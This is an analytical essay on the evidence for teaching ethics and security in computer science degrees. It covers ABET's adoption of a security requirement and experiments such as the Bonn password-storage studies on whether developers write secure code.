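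In early 2021, Toronto's team gave two ethics modules to students in one programming course and none to a comparison group in another. Somerset summarises the design and results in *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*. Before and after, students answered six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them, for a maximum score of 42. The average score rose from 28.1 to 32.4 among the 217 students who had the modules, and from 27.9 to 28.2 among the 624 who did not. The difference between the groups is a little over half a point on each seven-point question, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is large for a few hours of teaching.

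The students were not randomly assigned, and the two courses differed. Women made up 38 per cent of the comparison group and 24 per cent of the other. The nearly equal starting scores make this less worrying. A more serious limit is that the scale measures how able students feel, and a student can feel much more confident after a good discussion but still miss the next privacy problem in an assignment.

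The gains in attitudes also faded. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises a second study, in which Toronto's team followed students through several courses. The first module raised scores again, and extra modules in the same semester added nothing. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module brought them back to the earlier level. The team concluded that a modest number of modules, spread over the degree, may be enough to sustain the gains (University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*). That is a sensible conclusion for planning a degree, but graduates get no further modules. If the effect wears off in the few months between semesters, it may not last through a first year at work.

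In *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, Kopec and colleagues (2022) surveyed 189 Northeastern students before and after the modules and found small shifts in attitude. They published their plan of analysis in advance, which stopped them from picking out flattering results afterwards, but they had no comparison group. They pointed out that studying conduct would require tracking graduates into their jobs.

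Most of the field's evidence has the same limits. Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 papers on teaching ethics in computing from the four decades up to 2022. About 69 per cent evaluated the teaching, mostly through students' self-reports, course evaluations and instructors' own reflections. Surprisingly few assessed students' knowledge, although an exam can measure it. Researchers have pooled studies of ethics training for scientists in meta-analyses, but Brown and colleagues found the computing papers too varied to yield even a common set of teaching guidelines.

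### Evidence from the workplace

Toronto's third study came closest to following students into work. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed students about whether they recognised ethical issues in their industry or research placements and whether the modules had helped them to deal with any. The answers suggested that the modules can help, though Horton and colleagues wrote that the questions needed further study. Horton made a stronger claim in the university's own account, saying there was evidence that students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work". But a student who remembers a module well may credit it with something they would have noticed anyway, and nobody observed the placements. The study also did not follow students into permanent jobs after graduation.

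A larger survey included people already in work, but questioned participants only once. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, surveyed two samples of American computing students and professionals, 474 and 464 people, to develop a standard scale for ethical attitudes. Those who had completed an ethics or professionalism course were more confident that they could raise ethical concerns (a standardised coefficient of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and that employers would respond (0.27). On a separate measure, they were somewhat more inclined to believe that technology can solve any problem (0.17), a belief few ethics teachers would want to encourage.

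Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with industry experience whether they had noticed an ethical problem at work and whether they had acted on it, such as by raising it with a manager or refusing the task. Among the 132 who had noticed one, those who acted scored higher on confidence (0.16) and on faith in employers (0.21). Padiyath and colleagues caution that acting may itself build confidence, and they did not report whether people who had taken a course were more likely to act. The findings therefore don't establish that courses lead people to act by making them more confident. Even if both relationships were causal, the effect of courses on action through confidence would be about 0.05 (0.30 × 0.16), far too small to detect among 132 people.

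In the most recent study, Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States during their job searches. Nearly all had received some compulsory ethics teaching. On average, they ranked pay first and ethical concerns last among six considerations in choosing a job. About 65 per cent had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

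The survey then compared each person's stated concerns with the companies on their list and pointed out any conflicts, such as when someone who objected to military work had applied to a company with military contracts. Only 55 per cent of those with a conflict said they were now less likely to apply. Others replied that the pay was too good, that every large company did such things, or that somebody else would take the job. Several were desperate for work, in a year when vacancies for new graduates had collapsed.

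These were real applications, though self-reported, so the survey comes closer to measuring behaviour than any vignette does. It can't show that ethics teaching failed, because Abdalla and colleagues recruited a small sample of volunteers and had no comparison group of students without such teaching, who might have cared even less. Applying to Microsoft is also not obviously unethical, and a conscientious engineer might do more good inside such a company than outside it. The survey is still relevant to teaching because, of its five issues, respondents worried least about military use of their work, which was missing from every syllabus that Fiesler and colleagues read.

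No study has followed graduates into their jobs and compared what they did with and without an ethics module or course, using otherwise comparable groups. The evidence on computing ethics is strongest for attitudes, where teaching produces a clear short-term gain. A small test of a document detected no effect on intentions. The evidence on behaviour consists only of people's own accounts, without a sound comparison. Concern may even fall during a degree, as Cech found among engineering students.

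### Noticing a problem and speaking up

Defenders of embedded ethics can reply that vignettes test the wrong ability. Sheila McIlraith, one of the leaders of Toronto's programme, says that it aims to teach students "how to think, not what to think", so that they identify ethical questions when writing code and designing systems. A vignette gives participants a problem that someone else has already identified, along with two possible answers. At work, a developer has to notice without being told that a database holds more about customers than the product needs, explain why this matters, and persuade a manager who wants to ship soon. A course could improve these skills without changing any answers on McNamara's questionnaire.

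*Facing Computer Ethics Dilemmas* (Hedayati Mehdiabadi, 2019), a classroom study of three computing dilemmas, supports part of this reply. It compared 33 computer science students in a computing ethics course with 40 students from other subjects in a business ethics course. In one dilemma, a manager wanted an application delivered before the team had tested it properly. Fourteen of the computer science students would have refused to sign it off, compared with four of the others. But 15 of the others proposed raising their concerns and convincing the managers, and none of the computer science students did. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the course, since the groups differed in subject as well as teaching. It does show that someone can be able to judge a case without being able to argue it with a boss, and a two-option vignette measures only the ability to judge.

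In another dilemma, a programmer built a website with a quiz that always recommended the client's drug, and a woman who took the drug killed herself. Thirty of the 40 business ethics students thought the programmer had done nothing wrong, compared with 12 of the 33 computer scientists. Some of the computer scientists who blamed the programmer cited scientists who had worked for the Nazis. A concrete case seems to have stayed with them, as it did with the students who knew about Volkswagen, and this one came from a lecture in their course.

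The defenders' reply is reasonable, but researchers could test its claim and mostly haven't. If courses teach people to notice problems, students who have taken one should notice more of them without being prompted. A teacher could set an ordinary programming task with an ethical fault in the specification, such as a form that asks for data the product does not need, and count how many students object. Gotterbarn's exercise, which included secret requests for dishonest changes to the software, came close to this by the early 1990s. To be an experiment, it needed only a second class without the ethics teaching.

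Noticing a conflict would still not guarantee action. In Abdalla's survey, 50 to 83 per cent of the people facing a conflict, depending on the issue, had some awareness of the company's conduct when they applied. They also underestimated how many colleagues shared their concerns. While 22 per cent were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, they guessed that only 1 per cent of the field felt the same. People who expect to be alone in objecting have a good reason to keep quiet, and a course could correct that mistaken expectation in an afternoon by polling the class.

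## How security entered computer science accreditation

Ethics became compulsory in accredited computer science degrees in 1990. Security became compulsory only in 2019, although attacks and the needs of employers and governments had been reasons to teach it for decades. CSAB's early criteria left security out of the compulsory core.

### A subject for specialists

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. By the usual estimate it reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of those connected, and overloaded many of them. The Morris worm guessed weak passwords and exploited faults in common software. One fault was a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more input than it has set memory aside for, and the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory. An attacker can craft the surplus to make the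 machine run the attacker's own instructions. Programmers can prevent this by checking the length of the input, which a second-year student can learn to do.

Martin and Holz credited publicity about computer viruses with helping to make ethics compulsory, but the 1990 accreditation rules did not yet include security. The position was similar in Britain. CPHC, which represents university computing departments there, recalled in *Integrating Cybersecurity into Computer Science Curricula* (2014) that very few courses had paid security any significant attention twenty years earlier.

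The US government responded by trying to train more security specialists. In May 1998 President Clinton issued a directive on protecting critical infrastructure, which led to a programme of university centres. According to Idaho State University, the programme aimed to make the national information infrastructure less vulnerable by producing more professionals with security expertise. In May 1999 the National Security Agency named the first seven Centers of Academic Excellence, citing growing demand for such professionals (NSA press release, 1999). By 2024 the programme had more than 480 institutions (CAE Community, *Program Book 2024*, 2024).

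A university can earn this status without changing its computer science degree. NSA's *NCAE-C 2025 Designation/Re-designation Requirements and Application Process* (2025) requires a university to first submit a programme of study in security, which may be a degree, minor or certificate. The university must then show that it has a cybersecurity centre with outside advisers, a sound plan for protecting its own systems and its provost's support. Designation doesn't guarantee any money, but a centre on probation can't apply for NCAE-C grants, so staff have some reason to keep the centre in good standing.

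In his sample of 81 accredited computer science programmes, Schilling found that those at designated universities documented their security coverage a little more clearly in their catalogues. The difference was most evident at universities designated for cyber operations, whose centres are the closest to computer science. Universities with the research designation did no better than those with no designation. Designation may not have caused the difference, because universities that already employ security specialists are more likely to apply.

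### Security in the curriculum guidelines

CC2001 devoted very little of its core to security. *Computer Science Curricula 2001*, a University of Cambridge department's listing of the guidelines, gives no core hours to cryptographic algorithms or to "Security and protection", a unit under operating systems. Concurrency, also under operating systems, has six. Network security has three, so a department could follow the guidelines and teach its students about three hours of security out of 280 core hours, against 16 on social and professional issues.

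In 2008 the two societies published an interim revision. Its task force reported "urgent requests from industrialists" that every computing graduate be required to study security in some depth, and it described malicious software as a major threat to the industry, in a passage that Schilling quotes. The task force could only recommend that degree programs make security compulsory.

CS2013 went further and made "Information Assurance and Security" a knowledge area, with nine of the 308 core hours. Its drafters also wanted security taught throughout the degree. An early draft, *Information Assurance and Security*, kept only the topics unique to security in the new area and listed the others under the subjects where they arose, such as operating systems or networks. The drafters thought it was almost more important to record how widely security appeared across the degree than to define the separate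 area.

This arrangement suits security, since a lecture on buffer overflows makes most sense to students who are learning how programs use memory. As with ethics, though, some teachers may never set an assignment on the topic.

The 2023 guidelines rely on other courses even more. ACM's *Security (SEC)* (2023) gives the area six core hours of its own and counts about 28 more from the rest of the curriculum. Secure coding, for example, has two hours of its own and six from programming languages, software development and software engineering. In those eight hours, students should learn to prevent buffer overflows, attacks that insert commands into a database query, and several other common security problems. If a department's programming teachers don't cover security in their own courses, its students may get only the six core hours.

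By then security had also become a separate degree subject, with its own curriculum guidelines since 2017. *Computer Science Curricula 2023* therefore had to explain what computer scientists still needed to know about security. It says that cybersecurity graduates typically protect the perimeter of a system, while computer science graduates are responsible for what happens inside it, which includes writing code that an intruder can't easily abuse.

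### ABET's rule

British accreditors added security to their guidelines for computing degrees before ABET required it in computer science. ISC2 (2015), which certifies security professionals, reported that it had worked with BCS, the British computing society that accredits degrees, to add explicit advice on core security concepts to the accreditation guidelines. ABET also required security in software engineering, which its engineering commission accredits, before requiring it in computer science. Schilling traces the software engineering requirement to a 2015 proposal, which ABET adopted for its 2016–17 criteria.

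Computer science did not get a security requirement until the general revision of the criteria, which also rewrote the ethics outcome. A joint committee of CSAB and the computing commission spent three years on the revision. ABET gave three reasons for it: the 2013 guidelines, structural faults in the existing criteria, and requests to encourage innovation and to weigh the cost of accreditation against its benefits. The commission approved the proposal for comment in July 2016, and the Computing Area Delegation did the same that October. The delegation adopted the final text on 20 October 2017. Departments reviewed in 2018–19 could choose the old or the new criteria, and the new criteria became mandatory from 2019–20.

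The old criteria already mentioned security, in item (e), which also covered ethical and legal issues. The committee called this a "soft skill" requirement. A student could meet it by discussing who was to blame for a data breach, without learning how to prevent one. The committee wanted "a stronger technical requirement", and its draft added the "principles and practices" of security to the curriculum. ABET adopted the wording "Principles and practices for secure computing". The word "practices" is important because a department that covers only the ethics and law of security no longer meets the criteria.

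Item (e) was also a weaker requirement than its place under the heading "Student Outcomes" suggested. The commission treated it and the other eight items as characteristics of a programme. Departments had to enable students to attain them but did not have to assess whether students had done so. The exception was departments that adopted the items as their own outcomes, as many did. The committee called this confusing and fixed it by sorting the items into abilities that departments must assess and topics that they need only cover.

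Security became one of the topics, which made the rule more technical than before, but ABET did not ask for evidence that students had learned it. Ethics became an ability, which did require such evidence, so a department that wanted to save effort could reasonably put more work into documenting ethics than security.

The committee put the security requirement in the general criteria, which cover all computing degrees, rather than in the program criteria for computer science alone. Information systems and information technology degrees already had a substantial security requirement in their program criteria, and the 2013 guidelines indicated that computer science needed one too. A single general rule avoided repeating the requirement three times. It also covered newer computing subjects, which might not yet have program criteria and which the committee saw no reason to exempt.

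Computer science had been the only one of the three fields without a security requirement, even though it is by far the largest and its graduates write a great deal of software. *An Analysis of ABET's Revised Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (Debnath, Kim and Lu, 2018) compares the old and new texts and concludes that only information technology had required security before. That overlooks information systems, since ABET's *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2018-2019* lists the "security of information systems" among the fundamentals for those degrees.

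Debnath and colleagues also noticed that networking, operating systems, information management, and parallel and distributed computing became compulsory for computer science at the same time as security. To some extent the revision made room for them by reducing the required mathematics and science from one year, or 30 credits, to 21 credits. Opponents of compulsory ethics had complained that it would push technical material out of a crowded degree. The lower mathematics and science requirement must have made security easier to accept, although a department that wanted to keep its mathematics still had to find time for the new topics.

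ABET had widened the security topic to include privacy by the time of its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs, 2023*, so departments now have to cover both. The two overlap, but a company can guard its customers' records perfectly and still invade their privacy by collecting records it doesn't need.

ABET set a much higher standard for specialists. Its criteria for cybersecurity degrees, first published for comment in 2017, require at least 45 credits of computing and cybersecurity. Graduates must be able to apply security principles, and departments must assess whether they can. Other computer science degrees still only had to cover security as a topic.

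### How long the change took

The length of the delay depends on which start and end points are used. The table gives the difference in calendar years.

| Counting from | To adoption (2017) | To the first compulsory reviews (2019) | To the last programmes' reviews (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm (1988) | 29 | 31 | 36 |
| Industrialists' requests (2008) | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| Separate knowledge area (2013) | 4 | 6 | 11 |

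The last column accounts for ABET's six-year review cycle. A department that chose the old criteria for a full review in 2018–19 did not have to show that it met the new ones until 2024–25.

The worm is the most dramatic starting point but probably the least fair. In 1988 few programmers wrote software for networks, the web did not exist, and hardly anyone could have taught security. Accreditors also arguably acted sooner, because item (e)'s vague mention of security applied from 2009–10, 21 years after the worm.

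Even so, most of the 31 years passed before the curriculum recorded any demand to make security compulsory. Once a detailed guideline existed, the accreditors moved at a steady pace. The committee had been working for three years by 2016, so it must have started in about 2013. Of the six years that followed the guideline, drafting took three, comment and voting took a little over one, and departments had the remaining two as notice. Security could have become required ten years sooner if computer scientists had agreed earlier that every student needed it, while a faster vote at ABET would have saved a year at most.

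### Leading departments and the rule

In 2019 Jack Cable, then a computer science student at Stanford, pointed out in the *Harvard Business Review* that he could graduate without taking a security course, as could students at 23 of the top 24 American departments. He posted the evidence online as *Security requirements for computer science degrees*, a table with a link to each department's degree rules. By early 2024 Cable was an adviser at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian security agency. *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* (Cable, 2024) reported that the figure was still 23 of 24.

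According to Vumetric's *Wait, security courses aren't a requirement to graduate* (2024), the one exception was the University of California, San Diego. The repeat count is harder to check than the original because several links in the online table still lead to degree rules from 2016 to 2019. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of the same departments.

The accreditation rule on security had been compulsory for more than four years by then, but it did not apply to many of these departments. Oudshoorn and colleagues checked the accreditation of 19 of Cable's 24 departments in 2018 and found that 11 had no accredited computer science degree. San Diego, the only department on the list that required security, was one of the 11, so it had adopted the requirement on its own.

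The other eight were Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Illinois, Michigan, MIT, Purdue, Southern California and UCLA. ABET's rule should have applied to them, at least for the degrees it accredited, but Cable recorded "No" for all eight. They could still have complied, because ABET states that its requirements "specify topics, but do not prescribe specific courses". A week on buffer overflows in a compulsory operating systems course would count towards the rule but would not appear in Cable's table. His count shows how few departments require a security course, but it can't show how many students graduate without being taught any security.

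Even so, the list includes Purdue, which was among the NSA's first seven centres, and Carnegie Mellon, which has hosted a national response team for computer emergencies since the weeks after the Morris worm. Having experts on campus evidently did not lead either department to require its undergraduates to take a security course.

An earlier survey of 121 American universities, published in 2016 by the security software company CloudPassage, gave almost the same result. It reported that only one of the top 36 computer science programmes required a security course, and that three of the top ten did not offer one even as an elective (Security Magazine summarised the findings). The company had an interest in the result because it sold automation, and its chief executive used the announcement to argue that a shortage of skilled people made automation necessary.

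CloudPassage listed Michigan as its one exception and did not list San Diego, while Cable marked Michigan as a "No". Requirements may have changed between the two counts. Michigan also offers computer science through two colleges, and Cable links to the rules for only one. Such counts depend on which degree the researcher checks and on whether a choice from a short list counts as a requirement. In both counts, very few leading departments required security, and that conclusion is safer than either list of names.

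Outside the top-ranked universities, CloudPassage found one that required three or more security courses, Alabama, which required four for computer science. Allen Parrish, a professor there for 26 years, later led the effort to revise ABET's computing criteria and write the new ones for cybersecurity. He had at least seen that an ordinary computer science degree could include that much security.

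In Schilling's sample, 43 per cent of accredited programmes had a compulsory security course, about ten times the share among Cable's 24. The rule might explain the difference, but it might equally reflect the sort of department that seeks accreditation, or employers near regional universities who want practical skills. We can't separate these explanations without a similar count of accredited departments from before 2019.

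### CISA's campaign and the universities

Cable's 2024 article was part of Secure by Design, a CISA campaign to make software companies, rather than their customers, responsible for product security. More than 200 manufacturers had signed its voluntary pledge by October 2024. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, also appealed to universities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Make Secure-by-Design Possible at University and Beyond* quotes her as saying that professors "have a major role" in teaching students to write secure code.

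In September 2023 CISA asked a group of computer science and cybersecurity teachers what stood in the way of teaching security to all computer science students. Cable reports three obstacles. First, computer scientists treat security as a specialism, like computer graphics, that only interested students need. Second, departments have little standard teaching material and few people who can teach security, since today's professors trained under the same system. Third, employers do not ask for security knowledge when they hire programmers, so universities have no reason to change.

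Miller and Bynum heard the same complaints about ethics in the late 1980s, that there were too few trained staff and that the topic might not belong in the core. The doubt about the core is weaker for security, because few computer scientists would say that buffer overflows fall outside computing. But they can still think that security is someone else's responsibility.

The complaint about employers is harder to reconcile with the urgent requests of 2008. Both can be true if the people who speak for a company are not the people who interview its programmers. An executive who has been through a breach may tell a curriculum committee that every graduate needs to learn security, while the hiring team still tests candidates on algorithms, and students notice what the interviews cover.

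The teachers also suggested remedies, including adding security requirements to the accreditation of computer science degrees. ABET's security rule had already been compulsory for four years. Cable does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the teachers had forgotten the rule, thought it too weak, or worked in departments that it did not affect. Any of these would suggest that the rule had little influence.

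In a notice in the Federal Register (2023) on 20 December, CISA then asked the public to comment by 20 February 2024 on its Secure by Design principles and a list of related topics. The second topic was education. CISA asked for examples of companies telling universities that they valued security, and asked whether employers tested for it when hiring or retrained people afterwards. It also asked what had happened at universities that had built security into the degree, including whether students had resisted. At least one industry group, IT-ISAC, through which technology companies share information about threats, devoted its response to security in computing degrees.

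Little seems to have come of this for universities. CISA does not appear to have published a summary of the answers on education. In October 2024 its outside advisers, the CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee, reported on how to spread the campaign's principles (*Secure By Design*, 2024). They recommended a study of what large security failures cost companies, research on whether early fixes save money, and voluntary security assessments for critical infrastructure. They made no recommendation about degrees, though their brief was the economics of secure software, not education.

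Their findings do help explain why employers are so quiet. The advisers had expected insecure companies to lose customers, but found little evidence of it. Target lost 40 million card records in 2013 and was still one of the ten largest American retailers eleven years later. SolarWinds, whose software updates carried malware to nearly 18,000 organisations in 2020, had over 300,000 customers both before the attack and four years after it. The advisers also found no sound basis for the popular claim that a flaw costs 100 times less to fix at the design stage than later. Whatever its executives say in public, a company that loses little money through insecure software has little reason to pay more for a graduate who can write secure software.

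CISA had one other way to influence universities. Cable wrote that the agency was exploring security requirements for universities that wanted to become, or remain, Centers of Academic Excellence. The NSA's rules for 2026 do require applicants to show that they have integrated cybersecurity into "additional degree programs". This could bring the subject to computer science students at several hundred institutions, and it need not require much extra work from a department. According to Augustine, Jafarian and Ra, some universities hesitate to apply because they fear large changes to the curriculum or harm to their existing accreditations. At their own university, Colorado Denver, they found that the centre's requirements and the new security requirements for accreditation supported each other. But the NSA's criterion does not single out computer science, so a university could apparently meet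 it by adding security to a business or health degree instead.

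## Whether security education leads to safer code

Since 2019 ABET has required accredited computing programmes to cover secure computing, but it does not require them to show that their graduates write secure code. Researchers can check whether code is secure more directly than they can check ethical conduct, because they can examine the code itself. They have collected code from courses and paid people to write software without telling them it would be checked for security.

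### Unsafe code in courses and textbooks

Most computer science students take a course on computer systems, usually taught in C and C++, that explains how a running program uses memory. C has several functions that make it easy to write a buffer overflow, the fault that the Morris worm exploited. One of them, strcpy, copies text from one part of memory to another without checking that it fits.

In *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (2020), Almansoori, Lam and colleagues searched systems courses at 16 leading American universities for risky functions such as strcpy. They gathered 193,000 lines of code that teachers supplied and 567,000 lines that 253 students wrote, mostly from GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A scanning program flagged about 22 risky functions per thousand lines in the teachers' code, four times the rate in the students' code.

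A risky function can be harmless, for instance when it copies a fixed word into a large enough space. The researchers therefore examined 20 of the teachers' uses of strcpy and 20 of the students' by hand. An attacker could have exploited at least eight in each set. The researchers also asked teachers for code that was not public. The four who replied all declined, saying they worried about leaked solutions and had written the code without security in mind.

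Students tended to use the same unsafe functions as their teachers. They may have copied the habit, but an assignment about handling text would also lead both to use the same functions. Four of the universities ran a lab in which students carried out a buffer overflow attack, and at two of these the students used none of the most dangerous functions. Almansoori and colleagues took this as a sign that such labs work, but their figures support this only weakly. The four universities with a lab averaged 2.6 of the most dangerous functions per thousand lines of student code, against 3.5 at the other 12, and one of the four did worse than either average. Students at another university, which had no lab, also used none of these functions, because their assignments never needed them.

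The textbooks were little better. *Textbook Underflow* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2021) examined the 13 books that 25 leading universities used for the course. Only four warned readers about strcpy, and only five discussed security at all. The most popular book, used by 14 of the universities, explains how a buffer overflow attack works and then keeps using strcpy in later examples. Taylor and Sakharkar, in *'); DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, also found that two of seven popular database textbooks presented, as correct, queries that an attacker could hijack by typing a command into a form.

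A department could therefore teach buffer overflows one week, hand out vulnerable code the next, and still meet ABET's rule, which requires only that the curriculum cover security.

### The password experiments

The most revealing experiments concern a routine job, storing users' passwords. A careful website puts each password through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do and impractical to reverse, and stores only the result. When the user logs in, the site repeats the calculation and compares the two results. It also mixes in a random value, known as a salt, so that a thief can't look up common passwords in a ready-made table. A good hash function for passwords is deliberately slow, which slows down guessing. If a site stores passwords in plain text, anyone who steals the database can read them and try them on the victims' other accounts.

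Free tools can store passwords securely with a few lines of code. To study why programmers don't use them, Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues recruited 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn for *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), then enlarged the sample to 40 for *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018). Each student received €100 and had up to eight hours in a laboratory to finish the registration page of a social network. The researchers told a randomly chosen half to store the passwords securely. They told the others only that the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use.

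Of the 20 students who received the security instruction, 12 gave the passwords at least some protection. None of the other 20 did, and only two tried.

Afterwards the researchers asked the 20 uninstructed students why. Eight had not known that passwords needed hashing, and two wrongly thought their work was secure. The other ten apparently knew that something was needed. Two of them had tried and failed, three had cared more about getting the page to work, two said security was not part of the task, and three gave no reason. If these answers are accurate, a lecture on hashing would have taught ten of the 20 something they did not know. Most of the others knew at least part of it already, and either did not think to use it or decided not to.

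The questionnaire answers may overstate what the students knew. Screen recordings showed several of them searching the web while they filled it in, and one pasted in an explanation of hashing from Wikipedia. But the instructed group's results support the same conclusion. All 12 who succeeded had copied the security code from websites, and nine of them scored six out of seven on the researchers' scale, a score the researchers treat as the industry standard. The instruction gave the students a reason to look for a technique they could find with a short search.

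The students had taken between zero and four security classes, and those with more classes were not significantly more likely to protect the passwords. With 40 people this is a poor test, since the result is compatible with classes multiplying the odds of success by seven or reducing them to less than a third. The failure of everyone in the uninstructed group is better evidence, because any of them who had taken a security class got no visible benefit from it on this task.

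### Freelancers and company developers

Fifteen of the 28 students who left the passwords unprotected said they would have done better for a real employer. This may have been an excuse, or the experiment may have measured only how students behave in a laboratory. For *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues tested this by posing as a start-up that had just lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers online to finish the registration page of a site for sharing sports photographs, offered them either €100 or €200, and again mentioned security to only some of them. The freelancers learned that it was research only after they had delivered the code and been paid.

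The freelancers behaved much like the students. The instruction to store passwords securely had a statistically significant effect on whether they did so, and the higher fee did not. By accident, the code that the researchers sent to the first 17 freelancers already loaded two standard security components, which might have served as a hint, but none of the uninstructed freelancers in that group took it. Several freelancers "protected" passwords with Base64, which only rewrites data in different characters and which anyone can reverse. Asking these freelancers for security was not enough, because they also needed to be taught how to provide it.

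*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) added 36 company developers. They submitted significantly more secure solutions than the students and chose better settings. The difference could come from experience, training or the kind of person companies hire. An explicit request for security raised the number of secure solutions in this group, as it did in the others.

A developer who builds only what the client ordered can leave users exposed, because a client who has never heard of hashing can't ask for it. The uninstructed participants could reasonably argue that, as freelancers on a fixed fee, they only had to fill the order. But security education is supposed to cover this case, in which the developer knows about a danger and the client does not.

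### Whether training predicts safer code

Other studies let researchers compare participants by background. Acar and colleagues recruited 307 GitHub users to write three short pieces of Python code, one of which stored login details. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, 162 of them stored the details securely. This is far better than the Bonn students did when they weren't told to store passwords securely, but the comparison is unfair to the students. The GitHub users were more experienced, and they wrote a short function whose only purpose was to store a password, while the students had to handle password storage as one detail of a day's work.

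In Acar's experiment, as Naiakshina and colleagues summarise it, experience with Python predicted safer code, but being a professional instead of a student did not, and neither did a background in security. Elsewhere in their paper, they say Acar found a significant effect of security courses. This contradicts their summary, so the result is weak evidence either way.

Another experiment by Acar's team suggests that the sources developers consult matter a good deal for security. The team gave 54 people four security-related tasks in an Android app and varied what they could read. Those limited to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, wrote less secure code. In a third experiment, which compared encryption tools, participants wrongly believed that their code was secure in a fifth of the working solutions, and so had no reason to search for a better answer.

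In *Towards Finding the Missing Pieces to Teach Secure Programming Skills to Students*, Almansoori, Lam and colleagues (2023) watched 21 students at two American universities think aloud as they worked on small problems in C. Seventeen used at least one unsafe function, and 11 ignored every message from the compiler, the program that translates code for the machine. One student got a compiler warning that the function "gets" was dangerous and should not be used. The student ran the program anyway and saw it fail with a security error, but said "I think it works" and kept the function in the answer.

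Only four of the 21 students had taken a security course. The few who understood the subject well and wrote safe code had generally taken one, which is some evidence for training, though students who choose security courses probably care about security already. Yet two of the four first used "gets", which reads user input without limiting its length, and needed a reminder to apply what they knew. One corrected the answer after remembering that the exercise was about secure coding. The other noticed the mistake during the next question and said, "I forgot to check for buffer overflow."

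In the University of Maryland's Build It, Break It, Fix It contest, teams write a program to a specification, attack one another's programs and then repair their own. They know that security counts without being reminded. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2016), Ruef, Hicks and colleagues studied three contests with 116 teams and found that teams that knew a wider range of programming languages produced more secure code. Votipka, Fulton and colleagues then classified the flaws in 94 entries, in *Understanding Security Mistakes Developers Make* (2020). Although the contestants had some security experience and a strong reason to be careful, 78 per cent of the projects had flaws that came from misunderstanding a security concept, while 21 per cent had simple slips.

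The contest and the password studies therefore measure separate abilities. Developers who have security in mind often lack the knowledge to achieve it, and a good course could plausibly help with that. But knowledgeable developers often don't think about security, and there is little evidence that a course changes this for long. Matt Bishop and B. J. Orvis tried to teach both with a "clinic", where graduate students reviewed undergraduates' assignments before the undergraduates handed them in. According to Almansoori and colleagues, most of the undergraduates understood their mistakes better afterwards and took steps to fix them. But Almansoori and colleagues note in their later paper that students often used the safe practices only when an assignment required them.

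### The comparison nobody has made

No published study seems to compare the code of graduates from before and after the 2019 rule, or of graduates from programmes with and without a required security course. The experiments above used whichever participants were available and included only a few questions about training, as an afterthought.

Counts of reported vulnerabilities can't show whether security education leads to safer code. Public lists record flaws when they are found, which may be decades after the code was written, so this year's total is weak evidence about this year's graduates. The total can rise because more people are looking or have better tools, even if programmers are making fewer mistakes. The lists also don't record who wrote the faulty code, and they mostly cover products with many customers. If a small company stores its customers' passwords in plain text, the mistake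 will probably never appear in a list, although it is the kind of mistake a required course ought to prevent.

Each year's graduates also join a far larger workforce, so even a very good course would take many years to move any national total.

A direct test would not be expensive. Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026), in *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, repeated the password task with 80 freelancers and paid each $240. Of the 20 who received no special instruction, four stored the passwords securely at the first attempt. If a required course raised that share from 20 to 30 per cent, a study would need about 290 graduates who took the course and 290 who didn't to have a good chance of detecting it. At $240 each, their fees would total about $140,000. Researchers could use ABET's staggered review dates to form the two groups. Reading old student code on GitHub, where each file carries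 a date, would cost even less.

### Safer tools without training

A change to programming tools affects everyone who uses them, whereas a course helps only the programmers who take it and remember it. In C, the programmer must remember to check that text fits in the memory set aside for it, but languages such as Java and Rust normally check this automatically. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), by Google's security team, reports that faults in handling memory, including buffer overflows, fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after Google had moved most new work to safer languages. Google did not have to rewrite the old code, because most flaws are in new code. Nobody has a comparable figure for a security course.

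Language choice also mattered in the Build It, Break It, Fix It contests. Programs in C and C++ were the fastest, but programs in other statically typed languages were less likely to have a security flaw.

Safer languages prevent only some mistakes. A programmer can store passwords in plain text in any language, and the Bonn students did so in Java. Finifter and Wagner compared nine versions of one web application, written in three languages, and found no link between the language and the number of vulnerabilities. Protections were effective when the framework, the ready-made base on which programmers build an application, applied them automatically. Naiakshina and colleagues report that many frameworks also offered support for password storage, but developers almost never used it.

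The Bonn experiment shows why optional protection is much weaker than automatic protection. Half the students used Spring, a framework with secure password storage built in but not switched on. The other half used JSF, another framework, and had to assemble the protection themselves. Among students who received the security instruction and succeeded, the built-in tool improved the quality of the work. Every Spring user scored six out of seven, while JSF users scored between two and six. But none of the ten Spring users without the instruction switched the protection on. Spring made up for missing knowledge, but only a default that protects passwords unless the programmer turns it off would make up for a programmer not thinking about security.

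Security warnings are partly a tool and partly a lesson. Gorski and colleagues built security advice into a programming tool and tested it on 53 GitHub users. According to Naiakshina and colleagues, 73 per cent of those who received a warning with advice improved their insecure code. The compiler warnings that students ignored usually didn't explain the danger in terms they understood, and their programs seemed to work. Some students noticed a warning but couldn't tell what to do about it.

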